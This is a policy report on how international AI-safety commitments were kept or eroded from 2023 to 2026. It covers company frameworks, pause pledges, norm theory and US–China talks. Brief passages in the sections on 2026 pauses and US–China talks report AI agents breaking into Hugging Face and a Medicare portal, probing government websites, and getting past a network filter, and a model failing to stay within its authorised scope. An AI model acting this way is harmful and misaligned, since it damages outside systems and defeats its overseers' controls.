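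Some companies published their frameworks late, but Zhipu and Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so European officials may be able to read one that Mistral has not made public.

Other disputes are about reports on individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a safety document about three weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's safety institute, had examined the model. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, it told TechCrunch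 that the model was not a frontier model and so did not need one. The Seoul text sets no deadline for these reports and gives companies considerable discretion over which models count. Both companies could therefore defend themselves without showing that the public had safety information when their models came out.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can also stay in compliance by changing what it promised. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks at seven companies. Of 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and if those count as strengthening, only about half of all the changes went in the weaker direction. Zhu found stronger evidence that companies often fail to disclose changes clearly. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies did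 not clearly identify 64% of the substantive changes, or 30% on a lenient reading, and they failed to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings. Language models did most of the first coding, and no second person checked the results independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the findings.

Anthropic made the most consequential revision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had committed the company to halt development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set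 the pace, which could make the world less safe.

The company is describing how competition lowers standards, a problem it faces itself. The argument has some force, because a halt by one company does not remove the danger if a rival releases a similar model a few months later. But it also means the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when the pressure to relax safety standards is greatest. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could lower their standards together.

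Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment is debatable. The commitment not to develop or deploy a model with unmanageable risks has no exception for a company whose rival is close behind. But the same text allows a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments. That explanation was incomplete. Zhu counted 86 substantive changes in the revision, 58 of which Anthropic's account did not clearly identify, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

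Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause. They still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

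### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. Within weeks both companies had suspended some of their own work, though they had no international duty to do so.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took two weeks off from the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside systems, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several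 weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Accounts of the trigger differ. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India, summarising OpenAI's report, pointed to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

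These pauses show that a leading company can stop some work for weeks while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for as long as a serious danger lasted, which would be a far greater sacrifice. Most of the pauses also followed an incident, whereas the Seoul commitment was meant to stop a company before anything went wrong. Each company also decided for itself what to suspend and when to resume.

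One episode in August comes closer to the Seoul idea. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level of ability. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model, and paused internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls. The published threshold may have affected the decision, although the break-in at Hugging Face a month earlier had already given OpenAI ample reason to tighten its controls.

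### Governments' own record

The best measure of whether governments keep their summit promises comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which checks a sample of the promises made at each G7 summit. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and converts the average into a percentage. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) puts average compliance at 80% across 20 commitments from that year's summit in Canada.

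Two of the 20 promises were specifically about AI, and both scored 88%. In one, leaders promised to sustain programmes that help small firms adopt AI. Six members received +1, while Japan and the United States received 0, for an average of 0.75, or 88%. In the other, they promised to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Neither promise concerns the safety of frontier models.

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) reports average compliance of 92% with the G7's AI commitments since 2018, but this is based on only four assessments. One was about retraining workers and another about sharing research results, and a government could keep promises like these while doing little about dangerous models. The share of G7 leaders' AI commitments that dealt with risks has also fallen, from 21 of 24 in 2018 to eight of 47 in their 2025 statement on AI.

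The G7 scores do not cover the AI summits. Governments followed through on the summits' plans for a scientific report and a network of safety institutes, but they have not visibly followed through on the thresholds planned in Seoul.

### Did the declarations cause anything?

Supporters of voluntary texts can argue that the summits gave legislators a model that companies had already accepted. Anthropic had the first safety framework, and companies made a common promise to adopt such frameworks in the Seoul commitments. The EU's code of practice now includes them, and California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework in California can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

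On a sceptical reading, companies promised only what they already did or planned to do. The first framework came before both the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The White House scores also fit this reading. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%, although both groups had at least 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices suited the commitments better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models.

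Timing is one way to tell the two readings apart. If the Seoul promise mattered, companies without a framework should have hurried to publish one before the deadline. xAI's first draft is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, which looks like an effect of the promise. But the EU was drafting its code in the same months, so some companies may have been preparing for regulation.

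Another test compares companies that signed with similar companies that did not. Among the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, this comparison gives only weak evidence that signing matters. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and have no framework, but Zhipu and Mistral signed and have not published one either. All five American companies in the index both signed and published. In this small group, a company's home country predicts publication better than its signature does. That pattern is weaker across the full list of signatories, where the non-American companies Cohere, G42 and Naver published frameworks and the American company Inflection AI did not.

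Neither comparison shows whether a framework changed what happened to a model. To show that, an auditor would need internal records of a case in which a model crossed a threshold, the company had a commercial reason to release it, and the framework led the company to delay or stop. As an easier first step, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment and whether it differed from what they would have done otherwise.

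Even a legal duty may have little effect if it requires the wrong thing. Since January 2026 California has required companies to justify material changes to their frameworks. Zhu found that companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 60% of the substantive changes in three revisions made before that date and 67% in five made after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing each promise it weakened.

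## Are global norms on AI eroding, or only changing?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause and published a long explanation. This counts as a weakening of the norm if the only measure is whether promises are kept. A political scientist who studies norms would also ask why the company thought it owed anyone an explanation, because people rarely justify breaking a rule that nobody believes in.

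### How norms spread

Nobody can directly observe whether a government thinks it *ought* to follow a norm, so the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, look for evidence of that belief in how governments justify their actions. Their example is the US position on landmines in South Korea. The US kept explaining why it needed mines there, which it would have had no reason to do unless it recognised a growing norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore treat whether a norm exists and whether governments obey it as separate questions.

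In their account, a successful norm goes through three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. If enough governments adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and many others follow quickly, partly under pressure to conform and partly because leaders want respect abroad. Many norms never reach this point. In the third stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as most countries have with women's right to vote. It took campaigners from 1848 to 1930 to win that right in twenty states, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years.

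Finnemore and Sikkink suggest two rough conditions for a norm to tip. About a third of the world's states must usually have adopted it, and they must include some *critical states*, those without which the norm would fail in its purpose. France and Britain, which produced landmines, mattered more to the ban on them than a country that had none. The ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

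For frontier AI, the obvious critical states are the United States and China, where most of the developers are. The landmine case is less encouraging for AI than it looks, because a country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer whatever the United States does. An AI safety rule that leaves out the United States would not cover most frontier models, except where other countries can set conditions for selling them.

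### How norms weaken

Later researchers studied what happens to norms after states accept them. In *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, Panke and Petersohn (2012) argued that a norm starts to erode when states break it and nobody punishes them, and that it disappears once people stop describing the new practice as a breach. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they added that the result depends partly on wording. When the challengers are stronger than the defenders and the wider setting is changing, a precise norm dies because nobody can reinterpret it. A vague norm in a stable setting survives with a narrower scope. AI safety norms are vague, but their setting is changing fast. Neither case covers that combination, so the theory does not clearly predict what will happen to them.

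*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) distinguishes disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. In the first, the parties all accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In the second, someone denies that the norm should bind anybody.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example of a dispute over application is the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. France's foreign minister wanted to apply it to Myanmar, whose military rulers had refused foreign help after a tropical storm. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute made clear that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think this strengthened the principle. The ban on commercial whaling, by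 contrast, was weakened because governments went from arguing about how to apply it to arguing about whether it should exist at all.

In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found the same pattern across six cases, including torture and the slave trade. They added that a dispute over how to apply a norm is harmless only if it does not become permanent.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, object to the idea of norm death. They re-examined norms that scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and the use of mercenaries, and concluded that states had modified or replaced them. They also consider compliance a poor measure of a norm's strength, because norms can recover after many breaches.

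### Five signs to watch

Five observable signs follow from this research. The first, participation, comes from the idea of a tipping point, and the second, precision, from Panke and Petersohn's later paper. The third and fourth, compliance and criticism of breaches, come from Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, who call a norm stable while most actors follow it and still describe violations as violations. The fifth is money and staff, which matter because, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out, campaigners need organisations to work from, and formal rules and organisations clarify what counts as a breach. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, covers similar measures and notes that scholars using different ones have often reached competing conclusions.

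| Sign | Points to erosion if | Points to a dispute over content if |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | States leave, above all critical ones | States stay and argue about terms |
| Precision of texts | Definitions and dates vanish without replacement | Governments replace old definitions with new ones |
| Compliance | Breaches become common | Parties disagree about what counts as a breach |
| Criticism of breaches | Nobody objects, or the accused reject the rule itself | The accused claim that the rule does not cover their case |
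| Money and staff | Governments stop funding the responsible bodies | Governments fund other bodies to do the same job |

### AI safety from 2023 to 2026

Participation has grown from 28 countries at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to 90 behind the New Delhi declaration by 31 May 2026. But only about 50 states, a quarter of the UN's membership, have endorsed Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm, even if the EU's signature counts for all 27 of its members. The 90 countries are nearly half of the UN's membership, well above the one third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a norm's tipping point, but the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety". The norm that governments should discuss AI together may therefore have tipped, but not the norm that they should guard against its gravest dangers.

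The summit declarations have become less precise. The Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024 named two severe risks and included a target date, while the New Delhi text of February 2026 does neither. This looks more like erosion than a dispute over content, because the New Delhi text contains no rival definition of severe risk. Norms have become more precise in California and the EU, which have written parts of the Seoul company commitments into their own rules.

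The compliance record is too short and too mixed to show much about whether norms are eroding or only changing. By December 2025, about a year and a half after the Seoul commitments, only nine of the 20 signatories had frameworks with capability thresholds.

The arguments over breaches are more informative. When critics accused Google and OpenAI in 2025 of publishing safety reports late or not at all, both companies disputed how the norm applied to their models. Neither claimed that developers should be free to withhold their safety results. In its apology to the Australian inquiry in October 2026, OpenAI likewise treated prompt warning as something it owed. Both companies had commercial reasons to sound cooperative, so their statements are weak evidence of what they believe, but better evidence of what they thought the public expected of them.

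Anthropic's revised policy on pausing is closer to a dispute over the norm's validity, because Anthropic argues against stopping alone, which was the central idea of its old pledge. Other leading developers have weakened their pledges too, so the norm that a company should stop by itself when it cannot control a danger is eroding. It may be giving way to a narrower norm that companies should stop together on terms they can check, but that norm requires nothing of any company until its rivals agree.

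Governments have avoided this kind of argument about their own conduct. They let the target date for proposals on thresholds pass in February 2025 without a word in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard, that is a worse sign than an open quarrel, because it means the governments that set the goal did not record missing it. (It was only an "ambition", so they could also deny that there was anything to miss.)

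### The retreat from international institutions

Changes in funding and staff have mostly come from a wider decline in multilateral commitment that has little to do with AI. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to leave 66 international bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review he commissioned in February 2025. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Trump was still considering the review's findings, so the list could grow. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) justifies the exits on the grounds that these bodies operate contrary to US interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty.

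The 66 bodies range from the International Cotton Advisory Committee to the UN climate convention, and none of them regulates frontier AI. Three deal with cybersecurity and related threats, according to Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, whose author once led one of them:

- The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of 42 governments that defends free expression on the internet. When the United States chaired it in 2023, its priorities included AI safeguards based on human rights. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) received formal notice of the US withdrawal on 10 February.
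- The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries to build cyber defences and respond to incidents. It has more than 260 members and partners, including over 60 countries.
- The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats trains EU and NATO countries to deal with disinformation, election interference and attacks that combine cyber and physical methods.

The United States was a founding or early member of all three. Two larger UN bodies on the list, the Department of Economic and Social Affairs and the trade and development agency UNCTAD, also host talks on data governance and digital trade.

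The exit from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise probably matters most for AI safety. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). If an AI agent broke into a government server in a low-income country, even a prompt warning from the developer might reach nobody able to act on it.

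Other exits came before and after the January order. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk dates the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization to 22 January 2026 and says the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. On 28 September 2026, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before. ETV Bharat's *US Withdraws From European Anti-Corruption Panel* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying, "The era of writing blank checks to international bureaucracies is over."

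Money is short well beyond the listed bodies. The General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026. In January 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told member states that unpaid dues had reached a record $1.57 billion by the end of 2025. Aid has shrunk too. The United States closed USAID, its main aid agency, in July 2025, and Britain plans to cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Britain started the AI summits and has kept its safety institute, so a government can cut general aid to poorer countries and still pay for AI safety work.

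It is unclear how much damage the US order does. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) calls its symbolic effect obvious but its practical effect harder to measure, partly because the administration had already disengaged from some of the bodies. Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact* reports the view of Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, that Washington is being selective. The US still supports the main standards organisations and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates telecoms standards and radio frequencies. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, similarly sees the US as trying to narrow what institutions may do without abandoning technical cooperation.

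The United States still accepts the norm that countries should agree on technical standards. But it openly rejects the validity of another norm, that a large country should help pay for common institutions even when it dislikes their agendas. Technical standards for AI testing could therefore survive more easily than a UN body with a broad mandate.

### More leaders, more calls for oversight

The strongest evidence against a general decline in norms is how many governments now want to discuss AI's dangers. According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. Two calls for action followed. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed an appeal by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier AI models, and 17 states and ten AI developers had endorsed a call from a summit hosted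 by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

The rise from three to 135 is less dramatic than it sounds, because in 2017 few people outside the field had used the kind of AI that now worries governments. The comparison also leaves out the years in between, so it does not show how much of the increase came after the incidents of summer 2026. Leaders can also mention AI in a speech without accepting a rule about it. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal is a better measure because its 32 signatory states ask for something specific. A third of the UN's members would be about 65 states, roughly twice that number.

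In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argued that rapid progress towards global AI governance might become politically possible only in a crisis. The summer's break-ins were a mild test of that idea. A burst of diplomacy followed, but no global rules yet. Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, planned a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for 23 November that was not intended to produce a negotiated outcome. Gill described the risk-management framework on its agenda as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation.

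### Why did the shared language weaken?

Great-power rivalry is one possible reason. It helps explain why China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, the most precise summit text, but it explains the timing less well. The United States and China were already rivals when both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and both signed again in New Delhi. The largest change between Seoul and Paris was the new administration in Washington.

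That administration has also complained about how international bodies work, describing organisations on the January list as, among other things, "captured by the interests of actors advancing their own agendas". Similar complaints have arisen in other fields. In the four contemporary cases that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, disputes shifted from application to validity because of how fair people thought international institutions' procedures were. In their two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead. Both factors may matter here, since the United States is powerful enough to leave an institution and also claims that some institutions treat it unfairly.

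Industry influence is consistent with some of the wording, such as New Delhi's "industry-led voluntary measures". But companies already controlled their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments in 2024, when the summit texts were most precise, so industry influence could explain the later change only if it grew after Seoul. It may have grown, since much lobbying is private and would not show in the public texts. Developers may prefer voluntary promises to law, but that does not explain why governments stopped naming severe risks in their own declarations.

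The third explanation is that the norm was too young to have taken hold. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that domestic politics affects a norm most in its early stage, before international institutions have absorbed it. AI safety fits this well, since governments had been holding summits on it for only 15 months when the new US administration changed course in Paris. But age offers only limited protection, since the same administration has left the World Health Organization, founded in 1948.

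Later hosts dropped the language mainly because the norm was young, which made dropping it easy, and because the new US government gave them a reason to. Rivalry with China and pressure from companies probably limited how precise the texts could become in the first place.

### Was there anything firm to erode?

The most demanding rules, such as a duty on governments to test models or stop a release, cannot be eroding, because governments never accepted them. They have stalled before their tipping point.

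The objection fails for weaker norms that had some influence and are now eroding, such as companies' pledges to pause and the decades-old expectation that rich countries should pay for shared institutions. By contrast, the arguments about late safety reports and delayed warnings are mostly about how to apply existing norms, and they could make those norms clearer if a regulator or a group of governments decides what the companies must do.

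Governments also no longer share a description of the danger. Since Bletchley, the United States and China have not both endorsed a summit declaration that names severe or catastrophic risk.

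## What do the United States and China want from international AI governance?

Both governments say that people must keep control of AI, but they disagree about who should make the rules. China wants a large role for the UN and has founded its own international organisation. The United States rejects global rules, relies on voluntary promises from its companies, and has started to negotiate with China directly.

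### The American case against global governance

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but its delegation argued against anything stronger at the same summit. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, urged governments to reject global governance of AI. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that adopting AI could not lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralized control".

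Kratsios offered sovereignty as the alternative, which he described as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". In his view, countries should adopt good AI quickly and not aim for full self-sufficiency. The American AI Exports Program would supply them with packages of parts from the "American AI stack", the layers of technology from chips to finished applications. The White House said that buyers could keep sensitive data within their borders and that the packages would include leading AI companies from the buyers' own countries. It also announced a new World Bank fund and Peace Corps volunteers to help governments use AI in public services.

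This definition of sovereignty suits the country that sells the technology. A government that buys American systems still depends on decisions in Washington, which can change quickly. On 20 November Trump said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, foreign buyers may find it harder to keep their data at home. Australia would also lose the bargaining power it had from planned data centres.

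Trump's own argument is mostly about speed. On 26 September, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes". According to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he also said he would "rather not integrate" with China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

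That objection is reasonable against a rule that would slow only American companies, but weaker against one that would slow Chinese companies equally, because the American lead would survive. It also depends on a rival's systems being the main danger, whereas the models that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were American.

Another reason is distrust of international bodies, which Trump had already acted on in January when he ordered agencies to leave 66 of them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". But he has acknowledged some risk, saying of the technology at the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful."

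("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. Researchers usually keep that word for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the White House means AI in general.)

### Pax Silica and the White House accord

The United States does cooperate with other governments on AI, mainly on supply chains. It leads Pax Silica, a group that works to strengthen them. The group began in December 2025 with partners such as Japan, South Korea and Australia, and Kazakhstan joined in June 2026. According to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, members can expect technology partnerships, high-tech manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chains.

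In return, Washington expects members to limit their contact with China. The State Department warned that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". The word "substantively" leaves American officials to decide how much contact is acceptable.

At home, the administration relies on company promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*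 (2026).

The external auditor is the most useful part of the accord, since the Seoul company commitments of 2024 left each company to judge its own compliance. How much an auditor adds depends on who hires it. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, in an article carried by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, propose that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay auditors. They also point out that the accord commits companies to find and fix safety problems but neither requires them to tell a regulator nor sets a deadline for reporting. Those terms would have allowed OpenAI to handle the Medicare breach as it did.

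### China's offer to the rest of the world

In July 2025, China published an action plan for global AI governance that supported the UN as the main channel, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Founding members signed up in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The Korea Times counts 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia. Asia Times (2026) reports partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the developing world, so the two counts agree if China is the twenty-ninth member. Indonesia has also joined.

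Beijing presents the organisation as open to everyone. "AI should not be owned by major countries," the Chinese embassy in Washington said. China has also given official grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, an American research lab. Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana are among the largest recipients. Many Chinese models are also cheap and *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so a government that uses one depends less on the supplier.

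China's support for the UN also helps it find common ground with America's partners. After talks in Beijing on 25 November, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers jointly supported multilateral governance of military AI and an appropriate role for the UN, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. American restrictions prevent the Dutch company ASML from shipping its newest chipmaking machines to China.

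China's offer to poorer countries is partly self-interested. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Korea Times that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. China also trails the United States in chips, so it would benefit from a principle that major powers should not own AI, as would the countries it lends to. But poorer countries can still gain from the offer, and they have been offered little else, as the New Delhi summit showed.

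### Chinese rules, and whether outsiders could check them

China regulates AI at home more heavily than the United States does. Lee and Hedlin write that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, recently called for monitoring of models' behaviour, safety testing, and safeguards against loss of control. Officials from that agency and the national planning commission have visited Chinese labs to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

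But China has no central body for AI safety. At least four agencies share the work, and some of them lack the technical skill to assess a frontier model. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models, read its internal logs or order changes.

If Chinese specialists cannot get that access, foreign inspectors are unlikely to get it soon. China's absence from both the testing statement and the ministers' text on severe risks at the summits also suggests this. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who recommended the talks because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably recognize this too, which gives them an ordinary security reason to be wary.

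Outsiders can still test China's open-weight models without permission once they are public. But they cannot see unreleased models or training records, which were what mattered in the Medicare case. The United States is no more certain to consent, given Trump's view that a leader should not open up its technology.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks. The first dialogue took place in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American side, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing carried by Wallstreetcn.

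On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the governments to exchange good practice on *pre-deployment testing*, which evaluates a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. The channel would also let each side alert the other to *serious incidents*, which usually means events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or acts outside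 its developer's control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. American and Chinese accounts of the talks have differed since September, and the differences became more important after Shenzhen. In the Chinese account of that meeting, Xi called for continued efforts to steer relations between the two countries (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said on television the day after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China said it "respects" Trump's switch from the term "AI" to "super intelligence" (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026).

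| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "attaches importance" to Trump's use of it |
| Limits on AI (Shenzhen) | Trump: the two countries will set "joint guardrails" | The two sides should strengthen communication and coordination on security risks |
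| Military use (Shenzhen) | Bessent: people must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control; no mention of military limits |

The disagreement over the name is mostly diplomatic posturing. The military point matters more because, according to VOA, neither side's written statements include the understanding Bessent described. The Chinese wording does not contradict him, since "human control" could include control of weapons. But other governments cannot easily hold China to a promise that only an American official has described.

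Even Bessent's version is imprecise. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military actions", and the second would not cover smaller strikes. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from a Czech news site, Volny asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. President Biden and Xi set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

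Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still, and he gave no details or date. He announced them eight weeks after rejecting brakes on AI. He may have changed his mind about the danger, since KJZZ notes that technology outages in the United States had led him to replace his cyber director. Or he may have objected only to limits set by the UN or other governments. The second explanation fits better, because the administration has negotiated with China while continuing to oppose global rules.

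The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Public reports do not yet show whether it took place or what resulted.

Holding the AI talks within the trade negotiations gets the subject attention from senior officials, who already meet there, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety work. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders met anyway, which is mildly encouraging. The next test comes in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami with their tariff truce still unsettled.

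### Neither government has the data

The incident channel is limited by what the two governments know, and Lee and Hedlin argue that neither knows enough. Some US states require developers to report safety incidents, but federal bills to do the same have stalled. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, is designing ways to report breaches and other incidents, but it is not a regulator. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of only $15 million.

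If the channel had existed in June 2026, it could have carried news of the Medicare breach only after OpenAI noticed the breach and chose to tell Washington.

The Chinese government could more easily order its companies to report, but it would then have to decide which agency receives the reports and who can understand them. Incidents involving open-weight models are harder to report because, once a company has published a model, it sees much less of how people use, alter or abuse it, and may have no record of an incident. Zhipu and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are working on a partial solution, a system that sorts models into three groups before release. Developers could publish green models in full, would release yellow ones in stages with access for vetted researchers, and would hold red ones until a review was complete.

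Each government also has reasons to withhold what it does know. A useful report reveals what a model can do and which systems are vulnerable to it. Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, so a Chinese official who reported an incident would supply evidence for that charge. The channel is therefore probably most useful when both countries face the same threat, such as an agent that neither controls, and least useful when one government or its companies caused the harm.

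Even with good data, the channel would work only after something had gone wrong. Abiri (2026) argues in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's planned exchange on testing practices is a step in that direction, but it would not oblige any company to adopt them.

### Kazakhstan joins both sides

Many countries want to keep both powers as suppliers. Kazakhstan, with about 21 million people, has gone furthest. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

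The country has critical minerals and cheap electricity, which both the United States and China want. It signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Local officials say Chinese direct investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Membership of the Chinese organisation may also give it a voice in setting AI standards, which few countries of its size have.

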